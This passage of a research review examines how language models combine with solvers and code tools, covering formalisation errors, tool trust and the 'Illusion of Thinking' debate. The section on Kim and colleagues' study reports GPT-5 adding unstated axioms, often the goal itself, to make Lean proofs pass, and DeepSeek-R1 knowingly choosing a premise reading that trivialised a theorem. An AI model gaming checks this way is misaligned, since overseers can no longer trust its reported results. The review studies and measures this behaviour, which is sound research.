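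In that study, Wang, Roth and their co-authors also read the generated code for the twelve problems that produced most of the solutions that contradicted a reference model. Every case was a mistranslation. In 38% of the affected instances, the language model had dropped one or two constraints from a long description, and in 36% its output variables did not match the format that the verifier expected. In 16% it had encoded a famous problem instead of the one described. The remaining 10% involved special values in the data, such as a zero that the model treated as "no connection".

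### Can a model find its own mistranslations?

Asking a model to review its own formalisation works badly because the model flags almost everything as wrong. On the logic problems, self-review flagged 100% of the wrong formalisations and 90.6% of the correct ones. Across all of Vaccarino and colleagues' tests, which also included two open-weight models, the resulting rewrites broke 11.8% of the correct formalisations.

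An alternative, DRAGO, leaves the rewriting to the model but uses fixed rules to look for errors. The rules might compare the number of objects in the question with the number in the code, or remove blocks of constraints one at a time to find which ones conflict. DRAGO keeps a rewrite only if it runs and reduces the number and severity of the problems the rules find. The method broke only 1.3% of correct formalisations and raised accuracy by 12.9 points over a single attempt and 8.7 points over self-review.

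DRAGO still can't reliably detect omissions, because a formalisation without the booking fee runs without errors and may not trigger the rules. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) uses another check, which translates the formula back into ordinary language, formalises that text again and tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rules that failed the check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far in meaning as rules that passed. A fee missing from the first formula would also be missing from the text made from it, so this check could miss the omission too.

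Models can also make a proof succeed by changing the problem. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in Lean. The models showed little sign of this when they wrote the formalisation and the proof together, even when the prompt told them which answer to prove. If they could not prove it, they usually reported failure.

The results were worse when Kim and colleagues fixed the formalisation first and asked for the proof afterwards. In 107 of 909 attempts, GPT-5 added an axiom that was not in the fixed version, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Comparing the two files exposes this. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the file, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start, which no comparison can reveal. In one case, it wrote in its chain of thought that a certain reading "would make the theorem trivial"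 and used that reading anyway.

Better models have reduced the errors that solvers can detect. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports syntax errors in 27% of GPT-4's attempts and 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Progress on mistranslation is uneven. Sonnet 4.6 correctly formalised 239 of the 242 sound planning problems and the smaller Haiku 4.5 about 174, but both scored about 77% on a set of 500 hard logic problems.

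### Computing instead of reasoning

A model with a code interpreter may find the right answer by testing cases and never explain why the answer is right. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this tool-induced myopia. They collected 1,679 competition problems where a language model had judged Python useful but not sufficient, and tested seven models on 1,000 of them with and without the interpreter.

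The comparison of reasoning covered only solutions with correct answers. GPT-5 compared each model's two solutions without being told which had used code, and chose the one with fewer errors. The last column shows how often it chose the solution without code.

| Model | Correct without code | Correct with code | Solution without code preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
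| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| Average of all seven | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% |

The average effect of code on reasoning is small, and it reverses for Claude Opus 4. The two models that gained most from code, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, were the only ones whose solutions with code won at least half the comparisons. But with code, the models left out 48.8% of the steps in the reference solutions, up from 46.2%, though some omissions may be valid shortcuts. Logical errors and unsupported assumptions became more common, while arithmetic errors became rarer.

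The solutions also looked weaker when the model had called the interpreter more often. Harder problems could explain both the extra calls and the weaker reasoning, so this is not good evidence that the calls weakened the reasoning. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model and found myopia in 54.3% of them. This confirms that myopia occurs but doesn't show how common it is, because the other measures had already flagged every solution in the sample.

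Two remedies have been tried on GPT-4.1. One adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The other is preference training on pairs of solutions with the same answer, one with a proper derivation and one that relies on code.

| GPT-4.1 | Correct answers | Reference steps missing | Preferred over ordinary solution with code | Step-by-step correctness score |
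| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No code | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6 |
| Code | 27.0% | 49.9% | – | 85.9 |
| Code and extra sentence | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9 |
| Code and preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3 |

The extra sentence improved the reasoning on two measures but lost most of the accuracy gained from code. Preference training kept the gain and made the solutions more complete. Both methods lowered the step-by-step score, which comes from a small model trained to judge individual steps and is unreliable on long solutions. Stronger models still had the problem in late 2025, since GPT-5's solutions without code won about as often as GPT-4.1's. When a task requires a formal proof, a proof checker prevents this failure because it rejects a list of tested cases as proof of a general statement.

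### Trusting the tool too much

Tools can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even when they work correctly. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. Without tools, the model gave 99% probability to the correct option, which accepted both 98,770 and the equivalent expression C(85,3). After Python confirmed that the two were equal, the model switched to an option that listed only the number and gave that option 99%.

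The paper, by the same group as the ReasonZoo comparison, predicts where such losses occur. If p is the probability that the model gives the correct answer before using a tool, its log-odds are η = ln(p / (1 − p)). Let ν be the log-odds that the tool's output supports, and λ the weight that the model gives this output, between 0 and 1. The log-odds after using the tool are

ρ = η + λ(ν − η)

Suppose the output supports the correct answer with 80% probability and gets a weight of 0.5. A model that started at 30% then rises to about 57%, but one that started at 95% falls to about 90%. Since the tool's support varies, the best weight is zero whenever η is at least as high as the average ν. Two independent sources that agree should make a model more confident than either would alone, but the formula cannot do this because ρ always lies between η and ν.

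Zhao and colleagues tested the prediction on three open-weight models with up to about 30 billion parameters, giving them Python and Wikipedia as tools. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, tools raised the average probability of the correct answer by about 17 points over 84,347 comparisons. In the 11,521 cases where that probability was at least 80% before tool use, it fell by an average of 15.5 points, and 15.9% of these cases went from right to wrong.

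Some of this fall is inevitable, because a high probability has more room to fall than to rise. Zhao and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the changes among questions of similar difficulty. After shuffling, 10.3% of the confident cases still dropped below 50%, compared with 16.3% in the real data. Tools therefore harm confident models, but chance and difficulty could account for well over half of the drops.

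How a prompt presents evidence also matters. In another test, researchers reused misleading clues from cases where a tool had done harm, giving them to the models in different prompts. When the prompt presented a clue as a tool result, the models abandoned their correct answers 49.8% of the time. Adding a warning about how much weight to give the clue cut this to 19.1%.

### CASE, a controller for conflicting answers

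Zhao and colleagues' controller, CASE, gets one answer without tools and one with them, then decides which to believe. It never sees the correct answer, so it uses the certainty of each attempt instead. If an attempt gives probability p(a) to each of n options, its certainty is

c = 1 + (Σₐ p(a) ln p(a)) / ln n

An attempt's certainty is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if it is spread evenly. With four options, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a certainty of 0.88, while 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 0.32. Each attempt's answer gets a vote weighted by its certainty. If the attempts with and without tools favour the same answer by a large enough margin, CASE stops. If they disagree, it runs another attempt of the kind that is losing. If they agree but the margin is small, it runs another of the kind with the smaller margin. This continues until the answer is clear or the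 budget runs out.

Given one attempt with tools and one without, CASE scored 2 to 4 points higher than choosing between them at random. Random choice scores the average of the two methods, so a fairer test would compare CASE with the better method. CASE kept the right answer in 60% to 81% of cases where only the attempt without tools was correct, and in 51% to 71% of cases where only the attempt with tools was. It needs at least two attempts per question and a fixed list of possible answers, and most research problems don't have such a list.

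### Trusting the tool too little

Models trained to use Python often make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct result. In an example from *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Python returned the correct answer, 17, but the model kept its own answer of 18. In the paper's tests of four models on four sets of mathematics problems, this mistake accounted for at least 15% of each model's errors on each set.

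One remedy needs no training. Software measures how confident the model was while writing its code by averaging the probabilities of its most likely tokens. If the average is high, the software inserts an instruction to accept the result. Otherwise it inserts an instruction to use the result to reconsider the reasoning. This method raised average scores by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight older open models, with the largest gain for ReTool-32B. However, confident code can still contain the wrong equation, so the method could make errors in translating the problem into code harder to notice.

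The two papers seem to disagree about whether models trust tools too much or too little, but they tested different models on different questions. A computed distance also deserves more trust than a Wikipedia passage, so a single rule for how much to trust every tool would correct one mistake and encourage the other.

### Calling tools too often or not enough

*TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, May 2026) compared eight systems with and without tools on 500 questions from each of six datasets. It also checked whether text or numbers in the tool output matched the final answer.

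| Dataset | Main skill | Average change with tools | Answers that tool output supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Word problems | −3.3 points | 52% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | −2.4 points | 43% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | −0.6 points | 26% |
| SimpleQA | Recalling single facts | +25.9 points | 64% |
| HotpotQA | Combining several facts | +4.1 points | 66% |
| SQuAD v2 | Recognising unanswerable questions | −7.4 points | 31% |

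Tools helped a lot only when the model lacked a fact that a search could find. They didn't help in mathematics, even though the models had a higher token limit with tools. The low support in mathematics doesn't prove that models ignored Python, because a useful intermediate result can differ from the final answer.

A stronger model did not necessarily choose tools better. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o rose from 42.4% to 73.2% with tools, while the much newer GPT-5.4 fell from 46.2% to 40.4%. Across the six datasets, GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.2 tool calls per 100 questions. The benchmark required all models to call tools by writing special tags rather than through their developers' interfaces, which may have discouraged GPT-5.4 from using tools. The GPT models in Codex also didn't use the physics tools until they were given a note instructing them to.

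Training can also make a model overuse its tools. Search-R1, a model trained to use a search engine, gained 62.8 points on SimpleQA with tools but lost 32.6 on SQuAD v2, where extra passages can make an unanswerable question look answerable. *FormalProofBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in proof writing, where models repeatedly search Lean's library for theorems that do not exist. Stronger models tended to run their proofs early and search only to fill gaps. Still, the number of runs was a weak predictor of success, since GPT-5 did well with very few and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly with many.

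## Where does the reasoning take place in a hybrid system?

Where the reasoning takes place depends on the problem. When a problem has a known mechanical procedure, like the search behind a zebra puzzle, the solver does most of the reasoning once someone has stated the problem formally. When the method itself is missing, as in a research proof, the model does most of it. Researchers still disagree about the general case, partly because they mean different things by reasoning. Their disagreement became public in 2025 in a dispute over a paper from Apple.

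### Who says what

Some researchers place the reasoning outside the model. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves. In their design, the model proposes a plan, and outside programs check it and send any problems they find back to the model until a plan passes, so any guarantee that the plan is correct comes from those programs.

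One argument for leaving the reasoning to a solver is that a network does the same amount of computation for every token, while some logic questions need far more work than others. Another is that models fail when names change. Claude 3 Opus solved 48.2% of a set of block-stacking problems, but only 1.3% once the objects and actions had misleading names. Renaming them would make no difference to an ordinary planning program. These results predate reasoning models.

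Kambhampati and colleagues also value the model as a source of ideas and rough knowledge, not only as a translator for a solver. "Tools Are All You Need", an essay in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), goes further and argues that a language model with reasoning tools is enough for true artificial intelligence. It assigns fast, intuitive thinking to the model and leaves open whether the model or a tool should do the slow, deliberate thinking. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made a related case for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

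Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI places the reasoning in the model. When Quanta Magazine asked him whether Lean had helped with OpenAI's proof on the unit distance problem in geometry (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026), he replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* also places the reasoning in the model but rates it much lower, arguing that tools raise a model's scores without improving its reasoning.

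A third view is that the whole system does the reasoning. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, describe models that are "thinking with tools", meaning that they make plans that depend on running a program. In one of their examples, the model uses ordinary mathematics to turn a geometry problem into an equation, then uses Python to test the equation for every pair of whole numbers in a range.

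### Testing the positions

The holders of these views rarely spell out predictions, but some follow fairly directly.

| Where the reasoning is | If the solver is removed | If a stronger model replaces the model | If a person supplies the formalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the solver | Scores collapse on unfamiliar problems, however much the model writes | The model proposes better ideas but still needs the solver | The solver can finish alone |
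| In the model | Only long calculations suffer, and writing more makes up much of the loss | The solver matters less and less | The hard part remains |
| In the whole system | Some strategies become impossible | The model also uses the solver better, so the gain need not shrink | Neither part can finish alone |

Removing the solver hurts performance most when the search is long. On the ZebraExtreme puzzles, gpt-oss-20b solved most with a solver and none without one. Sprague and colleagues found that models also depended on a logic solver for simpler puzzles, and Tong and colleagues measured a 31-point gap between running a program and having the model trace it. But models have won olympiad gold medals with proofs in ordinary language, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they cannot reason alone. Some of the loss also disappears when the model can write more, as happened in contest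 mathematics.

A stronger model often needs the solver less. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares models that answer a puzzle directly with models that work in rounds and check their progress. The rounds added 30.0 percentage points for a model without a long chain of thought but only 4.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in thinking mode (from 28.6% to 33.3%). Two-thirds of the puzzles were still unsolved, so the small gain is not a ceiling effect. In particle physics, GPT-5.5 did not need the specialist tools that Haiku 4.5 depended on for decay-rate tasks. In contest mathematics, however, Python removed a larger share of mistakes on BeyondAIME for Trice-30B than for the weaker Trice-4B, which suggests that a better model also makes better use of a solver.

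*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It tested an agent on 25 small games whose rules the agent had to discover. Every version of the agent had Python, but only some had to write a program simulating the game, and only one had to check that program against past moves. That version scored highest with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sometimes narrowly. With GPT-5.6-Sol at its maximum setting, an agent that only had to keep a written description also finished every level, in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The stronger model may have written just as much code, but it no longer needed instructions on how to use code. The games were public before the model came out, so it may have seen them in training.

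The clearest way to separate the solver's reasoning from the language model's is to write the formalisation by hand. Once the clues of a zebra puzzle are in formal notation, Z3 can solve it without a language model. AlphaGeometry's rule engine, which also works from formal notation, solved about half of its problems alone and most of the rest when a language model proposed extra points. The Riemann hypothesis had a formal statement in Mathlib for more than a year before Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, so the formal statement alone was not enough to produce a proof.

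The view that solvers do the reasoning therefore fits puzzles but not proofs, and the reverse is true of the view that models do it. The view that the whole system does the reasoning fits geometry and contest mathematics well. It is also the hardest to refute, because almost any result shows some contribution from both parts.

### Apple's puzzles

The Apple researchers wanted problems that they could make harder one step at a time and that models were unlikely to have memorised. They chose four puzzles, each with a size n.

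| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on either side of a gap | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, with no actor near another's agent unless their own is there | 11 moves for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

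The main comparison was between models that write a long chain of thought, such as DeepSeek-R1, and paired models that don't, such as DeepSeek-V3, with about 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move. The models without long chains did as well or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models pulled ahead on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were far from their token limits.

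The errors followed no obvious pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves with ten disks, but with twelve disks it made an error within the first 50. In River Crossing with three pairs, it failed after about four moves. Supplying the algorithm did not help. The researchers took these results as a sign of fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

### Output limits and impossible boats

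The first prominent reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within the month. This short comment, written largely by Claude Opus, objected that many of the failures came from the test.

Lawsen's strongest point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the Apple researchers tested such sizes and scored every attempt as a failure. Lawsen also argued that long Tower of Hanoi answers do not fit within the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not 13. Models sometimes stop early on purpose, and one wrote that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long.

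Solution length only partly explains the failures because, as Lawsen acknowledges, most models collapsed before nine disks. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* drops the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and its main results still hold. With eight disks, the solution takes 255 moves, or roughly 2,500 tokens, and the first mistake typically came around move 40.

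Bad luck over a long sequence does not fully explain the collapse either. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate that a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would complete a 13-disk puzzle only 44% of the time, but an eight-disk puzzle about 97% of the time. The Apple researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens, and it collapsed slightly earlier.

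*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To remove the length problem, the researchers asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still struggled from about eight disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable versions, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where few routes are valid. Lawsen was therefore right about River Crossing, and the Apple researchers were largely right about Hanoi. The results also show that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

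### The same puzzles with code

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing the 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Their success is weak evidence of reasoning, since the program is a standard textbook exercise.

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, tested models on all four puzzles with a Python interpreter. At size 13, none of the models solved any puzzle without tools. The table shows how many of five attempts succeeded at that size when Python ran a program the model wrote.

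| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3 Thinking (reasoning) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Blocks World | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| River Crossing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Checker Jumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Hanoi, the models' success depended on the interpreter. When they had to work through their own programs, none solved the puzzle with nine or more disks. On Blocks World, all the models had the same interpreter, but only the reasoning models could reliably write a program that worked.

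The other two rows look unreliable. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, but River Crossing with 13 pairs has no solution at those sizes, so DeepSeek-R1's four successes must come from a larger boat or a faulty check. Checker Jumping with three checkers a side takes 15 moves, which a short search program should find. Every model and method scored zero on it, which may mean that the answers were in the wrong format.

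Khan and colleagues compared how o4-mini and GPT-4o used a Python interpreter on the River Crossing puzzle. Without Python, o4-mini failed the puzzle with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable versions "logically impossible". With Python, both models solved versions of up to five pairs by searching exhaustively. At 20 pairs with a boat for four, that search is too large, and both models started from a flawed plan. When o4-mini simulated its plan in Python, the simulation failed, so it switched to a plan that keeps pairs together and solved the puzzle. GPT-4o ran its flawed plan and submitted an invalid answer. This is a single case, but the same interpreter helped only o4-mini solve the larger puzzle.

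In response to all such reruns, the Apple researchers argue that letting a model use code on these puzzles is like letting a student use software in an exam on integration. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. Researchers still disagree about whether carrying out a long procedure without slips is part of reasoning or only typing, and no experiment can settle the question.

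Whether current models still fail matters in practice. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that a training quirk in obsolete models caused the Apple results and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, though he cited no rerun of the experiments. Kambhampati thinks newer models have pushed the limit out unevenly and that, most of the time, they have probably not learned the underlying algorithm.

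### What written steps add

The argument that a network does a fixed amount of work per token applies to a model that answers immediately. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved how much a transformer's abilities change when it can write intermediate text before answering. They treat the transformer as an idealised machine and ask which problems it could solve with the best possible weights, for inputs of any length n.

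Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and the input is a long list of swaps. If some standard but unproved conjectures hold, a transformer that answers immediately cannot track the ball. The task is easy if the model writes out its steps, because it can note the ball's position after each swap.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What becomes possible |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve |
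| About log n | Hardly anything more |
| About n | Any task of the cup-and-ball kind, with a fixed number of states to keep track of |
| About n² | Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The proof has each written token stand for one step of a computer. Let TIME(t) be the problems that a simple model computer, a Turing machine, can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) those that a transformer can solve by writing t tokens. Then, up to small factors,

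TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

The left side means that t tokens are enough to imitate t steps, and the right side limits how much more that many tokens could do. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) obtains a similar result for networks whose weights take only three values. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on length.

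These theorems rule out the strongest version of the claim that only solvers reason, since a transformer could in principle do in about t tokens anything a solver does in t steps. But they don't show that training finds the right weights, and they assume that the network never makes a mistake. For example, a fixed-depth circuit can multiply, so the theory does not rule out a model giving a long product immediately. Models probably fail to do so because of what they learn.

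### What tools add

Lin and Xu prove two results about adding a solver. The first concerns a problem whose solution contains the output of a random function, an unpredictable string of m bits. A model that can call the function gets the string directly, while a model without access has to guess and is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million for 20 bits. A hybrid system can therefore find some solutions that a model working only in text would almost never produce.

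The theorem proves less about calculators than it seems to, because it concerns a random function, whose values nobody can work out by thinking. It therefore describes looking up a fact or taking a measurement. Python's output is computable, and by Merrill and Sabharwal's result a model could produce that output by writing enough steps.

The second theorem is about length, and it matches the experiments better. For any token budget, there is a problem size beyond which the model cannot carry out a procedure in text but can still write the program for it. Checking ten million numbers one by one takes a few dozen tokens of Python but at least ten million tokens of prose. However, the theorem applies only to carrying out the procedure. A model without tools may still reach the answer by a shortcut, such as using a formula instead of a loop to add up the first ten million whole numbers.

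Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python and gave it 512 hard olympiad problems, with 256 attempts at each. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only with Python and 1.8% only by the text-only model. On the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated least computational, the model with Python still led by about 9 points. Part of the lead may come from the extra reinforcement learning rather than from Python, because the text-only model seems to be the original Qwen3-8B.

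They also changed the training to favour early use of code. The first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and the number of rounds with code rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem. The model did more of its work in Python and less in prose, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same. How it divides work between the two on these problems therefore seems to be partly a matter of habit.

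### Arithmetic inside the network

Some calculation takes place before the model writes anything. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a transformer with only about 700,000 parameters to add or multiply two numbers from 0 to 127 in binary. They trained it on three-quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs, and it did almost as well on the rest. It learned addition in fewer than 50 passes through the training data. When they replaced the answers with random ones, which the network could only memorise, it had learned just 87.8% of them after 1,000 passes.

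Computing the sums was therefore easier for the network than memorising them. Maltoni and Ferrara think it converts the digits into an internal quantity, estimates the result from that quantity and turns the estimate back into digits. This fits the approximate path that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added two numbers.

They also summarise two earlier studies. Stolfo and colleagues traced simple sums through language models and found that early layers process the numbers and the operator, attention carries the information to the end of the text, and late layers calculate the result. Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The network represented each number as an angle and added by rotating around a circle. This method is a numerical approximation and does not carry over to a clock with a different number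 of hours, whereas a one-line program works for any clock.

These findings count against a strict reading of "approximate retrieval", Kambhampati's phrase for what reasoning models do, because a small network can calculate answers it has never seen. They are weaker evidence about planning, since each network learned a single operation.

The written chain of thought is an unreliable record of a model's reasoning. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. In another study, 30% to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had almost no effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Merrill, whose theorems show how much written steps can do, also co-wrote a 2024 paper in which strings of dots could replace those steps. Writing the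 tokens may therefore help a model even when the words don't describe how it reached its answer.

Executed code leaves a better record. In Hwang and colleagues' THINC, the interpreter produced nearly every final answer, so anyone can rerun the programs and see how each number was calculated. But it is still just as hard to see how the model chose those programs.
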